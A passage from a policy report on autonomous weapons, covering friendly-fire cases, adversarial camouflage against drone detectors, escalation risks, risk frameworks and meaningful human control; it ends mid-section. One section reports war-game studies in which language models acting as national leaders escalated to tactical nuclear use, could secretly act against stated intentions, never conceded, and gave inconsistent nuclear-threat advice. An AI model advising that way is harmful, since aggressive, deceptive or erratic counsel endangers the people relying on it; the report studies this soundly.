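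One problem was the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile, which was broad enough to cover types from all over the world. A Tornado descending towards its base fitted it. The British board thought the description should have been much narrower, based on the known Iraqi threat. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course, but they had been trained to fire early and trust the system.

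Hawley traces the problem back much further, to the Patriot's testing and design. Operational tests had already shown that the system could misclassify aircraft, but crew training never covered this. Designers had automated one function after another without deciding what the operators should still do. Hawley describes the result as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. The Defense Science Board also criticised the largely automatic operation, the identification system and the poor sharing of radar data. It recommended giving operators more control.

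More people might not have prevented the deaths, though. Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, according to a 2004 *Washington Post* report in the AI Incident Database. If they all used similar radar tracks and the same classification rules, the later opinions added little to the first.

Two decades later, a US Navy ship shot down another American F/A-18, this time over the Red Sea in December 2024. The ship's crew had mistaken the aircraft for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators ejected safely.

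### Deception by an opponent

An enemy can deliberately search for a detector's weaknesses. Russian crews' zebra stripes are a simple attempt at this. Researchers have a more systematic method, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts a pattern until detectors stop recognising objects covered in it. *VFACamou* (2026) reports patterns that substantially lowered detection rates in tests with eight detectors, while still blending into the surroundings. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes vehicle camouflage that still fooled detectors after researchers edited the vehicles into new backgrounds with different weather and seasons. Edited pictures are an easier test for camouflage than a real battlefield, where the drone also moves and may carry a heat camera.

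Making a harmless object look like a target endangers civilians more than hiding a real tank, which mostly protects the tank's crew. An army might park a dummy tank beside an apartment block to draw attacks away from its real tanks, and a drone that recognised only the dummy would attack without accounting for the residents. Decoys fool human pilots too, but not all pilots fall for the same ones, and they can warn each other by radio. The same decoy can fool a thousand drones running the same software until someone updates them.

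In a June 2026 letter to the US defense secretary, Senator Gallego's office (2026) warned that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons into hitting friendly forces or an ally's civilians, to get the ally to restrict American use of its bases. The office asked whether the Pentagon had assessed this possibility but did not cite a case. The experiments make such manipulation technically plausible, but whether any government would try it is a guess about politics.

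### Opposing machines

The programs controlling two autonomous weapons may each work sensibly alone and still produce a dangerous result when they interact. An army can test for this among its own weapons, but not against an enemy's, because the enemy's software is secret.

Suppose two countries patrol a border with drones, and each side's software always sends 20 per cent more drones than it counts on the other side. One country starts with 10. The other sends 12, the first responds with about 14, and after ten responses one side has about 62. If each response takes a minute, the number of drones on a side has grown about sixfold in ten minutes, though neither program contains a bug and nobody has decided to threaten anyone. If the software also treats 50 approaching drones as an attack, the shooting may start before an officer has worked out why they are there.

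Testers could discover this problem by running a program against a copy of itself, but they would be less likely to discover one that appears only when their program meets a rule they had never imagined. Limits on how many drones the software may launch without permission would help in either case. This argument about interaction is sound but limited, because it rests on examples like this one rather than on a documented battle between autonomous weapons.

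### Escalation faster than leaders can follow

An interaction escalates when each response is more violent than the last. Imagine that a drone mistakes a patrol boat for an attacker and sinks it. Within seconds, software on the other side locates the launch site and fires missiles at it. Other batteries then attack the missile launchers. Twenty minutes later, an aide wakes a defence minister and tells him that the enemy has killed 30 soldiers. He may have to decide how to respond before anyone has found out that the first attack was a mistake.

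Payne (2026) cites similar earlier warnings by Paul Scharre and James Johnson. On the other hand, losing a few drones kills nobody, so leaders may feel less pressure to retaliate, and a defence that reliably stops incoming missiles gives them more time to think. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the weapons are allowed to attack without human approval.

The closest experiments use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as stand-ins for national leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

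In 95 per cent of the games, both sides used nuclear signals that stopped short of using the weapons, such as alerts and shows of force. Claude Sonnet 4 crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, once. No model chose any of the eight options that made a concession.

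In a simulated war game, accidents occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one, and only that player knew it was an accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times when an accident raised its already extreme action to the maximum. Autonomous weapons pose a similar problem, since a government that sees an incoming strike may be unable to tell whether it was ordered or caused by a malfunction.

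*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested more models with a simpler method. Eight models answered questions based on 151 expert-written scenarios, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, depending on the model, and nearly all of these were threats. The researchers asked each question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. A model that may recommend either restraint or a nuclear threat in response to the same question is a dangerous adviser, even if its average answer is moderate.

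The two sets of percentages are not comparable, because Payne recorded whether a model crossed a threshold at any point in a long game, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Both studies used models that developers have since replaced. The studies are evidence that language models can give aggressive and inconsistent advice. They don't test whether fast weapons can act before leaders can respond, since no model controlled a weapon and no human leader had to respond to one.

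### Spread to armed groups

An autonomous weapon can spread to people its developer did not intend to have it, because software is much easier to copy than a tank. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the drone in Zaporizhzhia carried a small Nvidia computer that is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers. Staples describes the computer as a hobbyist product costing a few hundred dollars. Investigators also found the recognition software unencrypted and readable, according to *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026).

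Someone who recovers such a wreck may therefore get both the computer and a working example of the program. An armed group could adapt the program to a different target without training pilots, and police would have no radio signal to trace to an operator. The group would still need explosives, a reliable airframe and people who could make the parts work together. Encryption would make the program harder to copy, but a capable group could instead start from openly available recognition software.

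A well-organised group can clearly get the parts, so this danger is more concrete than a runaway battle between machines. However, these accounts concern a weapon that a state built and launched. We don't yet know how many armed groups will manage to build one, or whether they will prefer it to a cheap piloted drone.

### The human record and the Kabul strike

People also attack the wrong targets, sometimes even when they have plenty of time and information. On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians, and the Americans expected another attack.

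General Kenneth McKenzie described the operation at a press briefing published by U.S. Central Command (2021). Intelligence reports had mentioned a white Corolla, and one arrived at a compound that the Americans associated with the militant group ISIS-K. They watched the car for about eight hours, with up to six drones over the compound that morning. Men loaded the car with items that the team took for explosives. One of its stops turned out to be a compound with an aid organisation's office. The Americans had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence over the previous 36 hours, some of them contradictory.

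The Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias (interpreting new information as support for what one already believes) and breakdowns in communication. It found no violation of law. White Corollas were common in Kabul, so the description fitted many innocent drivers. Once the team had settled on this driver, his ordinary errands looked like preparations for an attack. The extra hours and cameras gave the team more pictures but no independent check.

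CBS News reported that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound, but nobody noticed at the time. Software that detects people might have raised an alarm, but it would not have corrected the larger mistake about the driver, which came from misinterpreting his movements.

### Whether machines do better or worse

The Kabul strike shows that human control does not guarantee accuracy, but one terrible mistake can't show how often people make them. The evidence on autonomous weapons is even less suited to a comparison, because neither Ukraine's hit rates nor the camouflage experiment measures civilian casualties. Determining whether autonomous weapons will kill more or fewer civilians than weapons under human control would require figures on who is killed in each kind of attack.

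*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examines US strikes in Somalia after the military introduced Project Maven there in December 2017. Maven's software detects possible targets in drone video and other data. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This counts against the claim that such software automatically makes war more precise. It doesn't prove that the software caused the additional harm, because the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017. People still chose the targets, so the result concerns AI assistance and not autonomous weapons.

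Shabibi also describes a 2019 attack in Barisha, Syria, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The software had found a real vehicle, so if he was telling the truth, the mistake was a human's judgement about who was in it.

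A fair test would compare the number of civilians killed in attacks with and without the software, on similar targets and under the same rules. Outsiders can't run this test for Maven, because the number of strikes it assisted is still classified.

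## How national security assessments classify autonomous weapons and drones

Governments classify AI by risk for several purposes, so an autonomous weapon may count as dangerous under one classification and be left out of another. Some policies grade a government's own uses of AI so that officials know which ones need extra checks. Threat assessments list what enemies, terrorists and criminals might do. Civilian AI laws usually exclude military AI. A claim that a government treats autonomous weapons as "high-risk" could refer to any of these, and the consequences differ a lot. For example, an intelligence report about foreign drones doesn't limit the government's use of its own.

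### The American framework of 2024

In October 2024, President Biden signed NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI. A companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), set detailed rules for AI in national security systems, a legal term for the government computer systems used for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar work. The framework prohibited some uses of AI and classified others as "high-impact", requiring agencies to take extra precautions before going ahead.

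Two of the nine prohibited uses concerned force. One barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing or carrying out the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. An agency could not, for example, let software alone decide which missile warnings reach the President.

The framework also listed as a prohibition the use of AI to estimate the damage and casualties of a planned strike, including whether civilians are present. Such an estimate supplies one side of the proportionality comparison. Agencies could still use AI for it, but only with rigorously tested software and oversight by trained staff responsible for such estimates.

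All nine prohibitions applied to using AI "with the intent or purpose to" carry out a prohibited act. This wording offers weak protection against automation bias. An officer assigned to correct the software's casualty estimates might stop reading them after a hundred good ones. Human oversight would then be gone, but it would be hard to show that anyone intended to remove it.

The high-impact list had seven entries, and at least two could apply to a drone strike. One was tracking or identifying people in real time solely by biometrics, such as their faces, for military or police action. Another was classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist to inform decisions that could affect their safety or liberty. The list also included some malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, although the Directive excludes cyber weapons. The entries were only examples, and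 any AI counted as high-impact if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create significant risks to safety, human rights or several other interests.

An autonomous weapon would easily meet this general test, but the framework's only sentence on such weapons left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to the Directive and its successors. News coverage could give a different impression. Stars and Stripes (2024) introduced the new rules by mentioning "lethal autonomous devices" among the possible dangers of government AI, but the framework put these devices in neither of its tiers.

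The sentence about weapons comes at the end of the high-impact list, so it probably exempted weapons from the high-impact precautions but not from the prohibitions. If so, a drone whose own software estimated civilian casualties before firing would have had to comply with both the framework and the Directive.

The framework made more difference to targeting software that is not part of a weapon. The Directive does not cover a program that ranks fifty buildings for an officer to bomb, but the framework would have classified it as high-impact if the officer relied mainly on its ranking.

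### Precautions and waivers

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to start taking the precautions for high-impact AI. They had to write down the expected benefits and risks, and could use the AI only if the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. They had to test it in realistic conditions and document whether its data covered the range of situations it might encounter. Where practicable, someone outside the development team had to evaluate it.

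Agencies also had to guard against over-reliance on the system and train operators on how it was likely to fail. These steps address problems that contributed to the Patriot shootdowns.

An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these precautions for a particular system for up to a year, and then renew the waiver. The officer had to explain in writing why the precaution would increase risks to safety, privacy or civil liberties, cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." In wartime, an officer could consider almost any delay to a targeting program an unacceptable impediment.

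The chief AI officer could not delegate the power to grant waivers, had to report each waiver to the department head and the President's national security adviser within three days, and had to review all waivers every year. A waiver could lift only the precautions, so it could not permit a prohibited use.

The public would have learned little about how agencies used the waivers. Departments had to publish the total number each year, but that total would not show whether the waivers were for translation software or target lists. The yearly inventory of high-impact uses went to the national security adviser, with no requirement to publish it.

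### High-impact AI outside national security systems

Civilian systems come under a different policy, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), usually known as M-25-21. It also has a high-impact category, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect such things as people's rights, health or safety. Agencies must take minimum precautions with this AI, have a plan to stop using it if it performs badly, and give it up if they can't adequately reduce the risks. M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses.

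M-25-21 exempts AI that is part of a national security system, so the Pentagon has to follow it for software that helps diagnose patients in a military hospital, but not for a drone's targeting software. A footnote cites the Directive as an example of the policies on "specific high-risk national security applications of AI". M-25-21 therefore in effect classifies autonomous weapons as high-risk, but that classification does not make any of its precautions apply to them.

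M-25-21 and the 2024 framework both apply only to the functions of a system that use AI, so a drone as such has no risk level. When a police officer flies a drone by hand and watches the video on a screen, there may be no AI to classify, but if the drone has software that picks out a wanted man's face in a crowd, that software needs classifying.

### The replacement ordered in 2026

President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memorandum called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". By then, agencies had been required to take the high-impact precautions for a little over 13 months.

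NSPM-11 has no prohibited or high-impact tiers. It sets general requirements, such as that AI must be reliable and controllable and that commanders remain accountable for its lawful use. It leaves the governance of AI in national security systems to a further policy, which the Office of Management and Budget and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, had 90 days to issue, until 3 September 2026. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. NSPM-11 doesn't require them to publish the policy, and it reserves sensitive matters for a classified annex.

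Under NSPM-11, the new policy must be consistent, "to the extent appropriate", with rules for civilian systems such as M-25-21. This instruction is the best clue to whether the tiers will survive. If the drafters follow M-25-21 closely, they will keep a high-impact tier and drop the list of prohibited uses, but the qualifier gives them plenty of room to do something else. The nuclear rule has some support outside the rescinded framework, because Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions in carrying out the President's nuclear decisions.

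Observers disagree about whether NSPM-11 makes American policy more or less cautious. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects that the memorandum removes the 2024 framework and provides nothing similar to protect fundamental rights. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* also describes it as revoking some of the Biden administration's restrictions. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, instead sees it as part of a shift toward more caution.

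EPIC and Klare disagree partly because they compare NSPM-11 with different things. EPIC compares it with NSM-25, while Klare compares it with the relative freedom the Trump administration had first given AI companies. Both can be right, but EPIC's comparison is the relevant one for risk tiers, because NSPM-11 abolished the existing tiers and ordered a policy that may or may not contain new ones.

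Without such a policy, the checks on targeting software outside weapons depend mostly on the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a congressional watchdog's report in which Pentagon officials acknowledge that the department's AI weapons and projects don't always follow these guidelines closely. That is a reason to doubt that internal guidelines can replace the framework, though the Pentagon might have neglected the framework's precautions too.

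### Threat assessments

Threat assessments mostly sort dangers by who causes them or what they damage, so autonomous weapons rarely get their own entry. The *Annual Threat Assessment* that the US intelligence agencies published in March 2025 covers the major hostile states one by one. It treats Iran's drones, like its missiles, as part of the country's arsenal. AI appears mainly elsewhere, in descriptions of China's plan to become the leading AI power by 2030 and Russia's use of AI to make deepfakes. One of the few passages that connect AI with drones is about Russia's use of AI in anti-drone equipment in Ukraine. Russia had deployed the V2U drone, which reportedly chooses its own targets, only a month before the assessment was published.

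The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Threat Assessment* for 2025 groups threats by the department's missions, which are public safety, border security, critical infrastructure and economic security. A drone's category depends on what it is doing, regardless of whether a person or a program is flying it. A smuggler's drone that watches a Border Patrol team is a border problem, the same model hovering over a power station is an infrastructure problem, and one carrying a bomb towards a crowd is a terrorism problem.

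Britain's *National Risk Register* of 2023 separates drones and AI more sharply. It lists a "malicious drone incident" among accidents and systems failures, close to aviation collisions. AI appears elsewhere, among chronic risks that build up over years, with disinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples of possible harms. Neither entry mentions that AI can guide a drone to its target.

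These arrangements make sense while people fly nearly all hostile drones, because the pilot's aims then matter more than the drone's software. They work less well for autonomous drones. An airport that plans only for piloted drones may buy a jammer and a device that traces the pilot's radio signal, but neither would help against a drone that needs no radio link. An assessment that omits autonomy could therefore lead people to buy the wrong defences, even if it correctly estimates the likelihood of an attack.

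### Military exclusions in civilian AI law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is a more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The Geneva expert group has agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically regulates them, which makes this justification less convincing.

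The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. Suppose a company develops recognition software for an army's drones and later sells it to a police force. The Act then applies to the police version, and the company must ensure it complies. If the company sells one product for both purposes from the start, the Act also covers that product, but not the army's own use of it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes "matters relating to national defence". States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention therefore doesn't cover a defence ministry's armed drone, but a state can choose to apply it to an intelligence service's surveillance drone.

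Whether a weapon is acceptable still depends on other law, since these exclusions don't make military AI lawful or safe. But they do affect what officials and companies get used to doing. The AI Act requires a company that sells border cameras in Europe to document its training data and test for errors, while a company that sells only to armies does so only if its customer or another law requires it.

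### Lists of AI risks

The *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio prepares for governments, contains very little about autonomous drones because its subject is general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. A drone's recognition network does only one. The report's subject would therefore include a language model that helped an army plan its drone attacks, but not the software that steers each drone into a lorry. This omission isn't a judgement that such weapons are safe.

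The MIT *AI Risk Repository*, a database of risks collected from many earlier lists, includes lethal autonomous weapons in its domain on malicious actors, grouped with cyberattacks and mass harm. That category fits an armed group that copies a drone's software to kill civilians, but not an army that tries to follow the law and hits a minibus by mistake, since nobody in that case is malicious.

The mistake would instead belong under lack of capability or robustness, in the repository's domain on AI system failures and limitations. If two countries' drones reacted to each other and started a battle, that would come under multi-agent risks in the same domain. Someone who looked only under weapons would therefore miss most of the dangers that autonomous weapons pose when states use them as intended.

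### The same drone at the border and at war

The American MQ-9 drone is a useful test case because US Customs and Border Protection flies unarmed ones to watch the border, and the US Air Force flies armed ones abroad. Suppose both run the same software for detecting and tracking people in video.

M-25-21 will usually apply at the border, because a law enforcement agency's surveillance aircraft is not normally a national security system. Software that compares faces with a watchlist is clearly high-impact if agents detain whoever it matches. Software that only draws a box around anything that looks like a person is a less clear case. If an agent studies the video before deciding to send a patrol, the agent is deciding mainly on other grounds. But if agents send a patrol every time a box appears, the software has become a principal basis for stopping people, and the agency should treat it as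 high-impact.

The answer may change if soldiers take over the same patrol, because the aircraft's computers could then count as part of a military command system, which M-25-21 exempts. This would have mattered less under the 2024 framework, which had its own entries for biometric tracking and immigration decisions. That framework also applied the civilian list of high-impact uses to national security systems when the activity took place in the United States, affected US persons or related to immigration. Now that it has ended, transferring the patrol from border agents to soldiers could remove the software from one set of rules without clearly placing it under another.

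EPIC points out that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover many noncitizens. This wording also matters at the border, where many of the people filmed by drones are not citizens. The memorandum can't take away their constitutional rights, but an agency that based its new guidance on this phrase alone might overlook them.

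Abroad, the armed MQ-9 comes under the Directive, because DoD policy covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions even on remotely operated armed aircraft. If the crew chooses each target, the drone is semi-autonomous. M-25-21 adds no requirements, but the 2024 framework would have added conditions on any AI that estimated civilian casualties and high-impact precautions for separate software that identified a person on the ground as a terrorist.

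The table also includes the other schemes. For the European rules, it assumes that a European border agency or army flies the drone.

| Scheme | Unarmed, at the border | Armed, abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework (rescinded) | High-impact if part of a national security system and used for biometric tracking or immigration decisions | Weapon functions left to the Directive; conditions on AI casualty estimates |
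| M-25-21 | High-impact if its output is a principal basis for acting against someone | Exempt |
| US threat assessments | Not listed, because it is America's own | Not listed, for the same reason |
| EU AI Act | High-risk if it detects or identifies people for border control | Outside, if exclusively military |
| Council of Europe convention | Inside, unless the state relies on the national security exception | Outside |
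| *International AI Safety Report* | Outside its subject | Outside its subject |
| MIT *AI Risk Repository* | Surveillance | Weapon development or use |

The civilian schemes impose more AI rules on unarmed surveillance drones than on armed drones. There is some reason for this, since armed drones are subject to humanitarian law and, in the American case, to weapons testing and the Directive. But those rules don't replace the AI rules. Humanitarian law doesn't set out how to measure the software's error rate, or require anyone to publish it.

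The American threat assessment would list an Iranian drone with the same capabilities as part of Iran's arsenal. It would probably describe the drone's range and warhead, which are easier to determine from wreckage and flight tracks than its degree of autonomy.

### The case for a separate category

The main reason to give autonomous weapons their own category is that the present headings divide a single problem. For example, investigators found unencrypted recognition software on the Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia. An analyst of the Russian army might record it as an advance in Russian weapons. A counter-terrorism official might see a tool that an armed group could copy, and an aviation regulator might not hear about it. With a separate category, one office would be responsible for working out how quickly the software could spread from the army to an armed group, and whether airports should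 prepare for it.

Supporters can also point out that an assessment that counts missiles and drones by range and number will not show how autonomous weapons fail, for example by sharing a weakness to decoys or raising false alarms in towns.

The most obvious difficulty is the definition. Just Security warns that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, which can lead to dangerous oversights when armies deploy them. A threat assessment that used the Pentagon's definition would count the decades-old Harpy as an autonomous weapon but leave out an FPV drone that a terrorist steers into a crowd by hand, even though the crowd would be in no less danger. If officials treated the category as the list of dangerous drones, they might neglect piloted ones, which are cheaper and easier to get.

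Critics could also object that a separate category in general AI policy would duplicate work. The Pentagon already reviews autonomous weapons under the Directive, and its engineers know more about missiles and radars than a White House AI office does. Writing a second risk assessment for the same drone would take time and might not reveal anything new. This was probably why the 2024 framework left weapons to the Directive. It is a good reason, but it doesn't apply to separate targeting software, which the Directive leaves out.

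Adding a few facts about autonomy to threat assessments would be simpler than creating a new category. Analysts could keep the present headings and state, for each drone they list, whether it can fly without a radio link, whether it can choose its own target, and how easily someone else could copy its software. A terrorist's drone would still be listed under terrorism, and airport security staff would know that their jammer might not stop it.

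Among a government's own uses of AI, targeting software that isn't part of a weapon needs attention more urgently than autonomous weapons do. A high-impact tier like the 2024 one would require testing the program that ranks the fifty buildings and training the officer who reads the list on the kinds of mistakes the program makes.

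## What meaningful human control requires

"Meaningful human control" is the proposed standard that people must understand and influence each use of force enough to be responsible for it. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them to does not meet this standard. People agree much less on how much a person must know, how close to the moment of attack they must decide, and whether limits set in advance can replace a decision about each target.

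### The origin of the phrase

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to two British government positions that seemed to conflict. A defence minister had told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note held that an uncrewed aircraft could lawfully fire using only its own sensors, without human approval, if its control system properly applied humanitarian law. The two positions are compatible only if "control" can mean that somebody once set up the mission. Article 36 replied that this alone cannot be enough, because someone always sets some of a weapon's parameters.

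The group listed three requirements. First, the operator and the planners need to know about the target area, why the system suggested a particular object, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do in that area, immediately and later. Second, a human operator must actively start the attack. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

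Article 36 applied these requirements to each attack. One attack may include several objects, such as six guns in a field. But if the drones then fly to a village and find a seventh gun, somebody has to consider the new place and the people in it. In its *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), Article 36 asked diplomats at what point human control stops being meaningful. The main attempts to answer this focus on the operator, the whole chain of people and machines, or the conditions of use.

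### Horowitz and Scharre's three conditions

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from how armies already use weapons. They concluded that control is meaningful under three conditions:

1. Human operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
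3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have had proper training, so that people have effective control over its use.

The first condition excludes someone who only presses a button that fires a weapon each time a light comes on. The second allows the necessary knowledge to be spread among several people. A pilot may bomb a building that lawyers and intelligence staff have already examined, and each of them answers for their own part. The third deals with a weapon that is lawful when it works but could attack many wrong targets if it malfunctions.

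Horowitz and Scharre rejected a stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and other experts. It would have required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Catapult crews had neither that awareness nor a way to abort. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, but can combine their data with knowledge of the missile and the wider situation.

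The conditions are realistic because Horowitz and Scharre fitted them to weapons that armies already accept, but for the same reason they are unlikely to show that any of those weapons is unacceptable. They also don't specify how much information is "sufficient", which is the hardest question, and an officer in a hurry and a lawyer investigating afterwards may disagree about it.

### Tracking and tracing

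In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) adapted a theory from the philosophy of free will. According to that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They extended the theory to processes that include machines and derived two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

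The tracking condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a commander would call off an attack if children were near the target. The system tracks this reason if it would hold back whenever children were there and would not hold back merely because of something like a shadow. One successful attack can't show this, because the condition also covers what the system would have done in a different scene.

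Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, so it would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. A drone that recognises tanks by the mud around them fails the tracking condition in the same way, even if it scores well in tests.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person has to meet both parts. Suppose the programmers know that a drone confuses tractors with armoured vehicles but think only the army is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but believes the drone is nearly perfect. Nobody meets the condition, although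 everyone may be acting in good faith.

Under this account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon to commit a war crime can have meaningful control over it, so control doesn't make an attack lawful. A weapon could also, in principle, be under meaningful control without anyone approving the final shot, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition on a confusing battlefield. Their conditions are more useful for explaining why control can fail than for helping a commander decide what to do in a particular situation.

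### The Red Cross limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has made more practical proposals. In May 2021, it recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* specifies that the ban on targeting people covers force applied directly against persons, not objects, so an autonomous weapon could still attack a tank with its crew inside.

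For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposed a combination of four kinds of limit:

- on the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature
- on how long, over what area and on what scale the weapon operates
- on the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- on how people and machines interact, to ensure effective supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

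In March, ICRC (2026) repeated the proposals with a small but important change of wording. The earlier text used "such as" to give the absence of civilians as one example of a limit on the situations in which autonomous weapons may be used. The new text uses "namely", which makes the absence of civilians the limit itself. The older wording might have allowed an autonomous weapon to hunt armoured vehicles through an inhabited town, but the new wording would rule it out.

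These limits are easier to check than what the other accounts require. A commander can write an area and a time into an order, and an investigator can compare them with the drone's flight log, but no log records whether the commander was well informed. A weapon can still hit the wrong vehicle within its permitted area and time, so the limits work best alongside requirements for what people know.

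### In, on and out of the loop

The "loop" is the repeated cycle of observing, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must approve each target before the weapon attacks. A human on the loop watches the weapon and can stop it. A human out of the loop can neither approve targets nor stop the weapon after activating it. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class, and matches "on the loop" most closely to its operator-supervised class.

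A person's position in the loop doesn't determine whether their control is meaningful. Someone in the loop may see only a blurred lorry in a box labelled "military vehicle" and have a few seconds to press "yes". A sailor on the loop, who lets a ship's gun fire automatically at incoming missiles, may have spent the morning checking that no airliner will pass nearby. The crew of a coastal battery may be unable to recall a missile after launch. But if they have watched the only warship in the area for an hour, they know much more about their target than the person approving the lorry.

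Being in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue, a person can influence one part of a process but not a part that matters more. An officer who picks one of fifty buildings from a program's list is in the loop, but the program has already narrowed the choice to those fifty.

### One operator and twenty drones

If one operator supervises 20 drones and each proposes a target every five minutes, the operator receives 240 proposals an hour, or one every 15 seconds. The operator has to approve or reject each one, so the system has a human in the loop.

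The operator has an average of 15 seconds per proposal to find the right picture, understand it and press a key. If one proposal in ten takes a minute, the other nine get ten seconds each. Proposals will also arrive unevenly. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly 12 seconds to review, queueing theory gives an average wait of 24 seconds before the operator looks at one, during which a lorry travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 400 metres. If each review takes the full 15 seconds, the queue tends to keep growing.

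The table compares what the operator can check in 15 seconds with what a planner can check before the mission.

| Question | In 15 seconds | Before the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Does the object match its label? | Usually, if the picture is clear | No, because nobody has seen it yet |
| Is anyone standing near it? | Often | No |
| Is it in the permitted area? | Yes, if the screen shows the boundary | The planner sets the boundary |
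| Who normally uses this road? | No | Yes, from earlier surveillance and local reports |
| Who is inside the vehicle? | Rarely | No |
| Would civilian harm be excessive? | Only in obvious cases | Partly, for a known place and type of target |

The operator can catch a drone that has labelled a haystack as a tank, but it is much harder to catch one that has correctly recognised a lorry when the lorry is full of flour. The operator would need some of the information Article 36 requires beforehand, namely the mission's purpose and the weapon's effects. The software would also have to show why it proposed each object, and the operator would need time to read the explanation.

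*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a similar danger for fighter pilots who supervise drones. If the software quickly offers a list of targets, a pilot may not notice that it has wrongly tagged a civilian aircraft as a threat. Long shifts could make this worse. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition* reports an undersea threat-detection experiment in which tired participants were more confident in their false alarms.

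### Control through limits set beforehand

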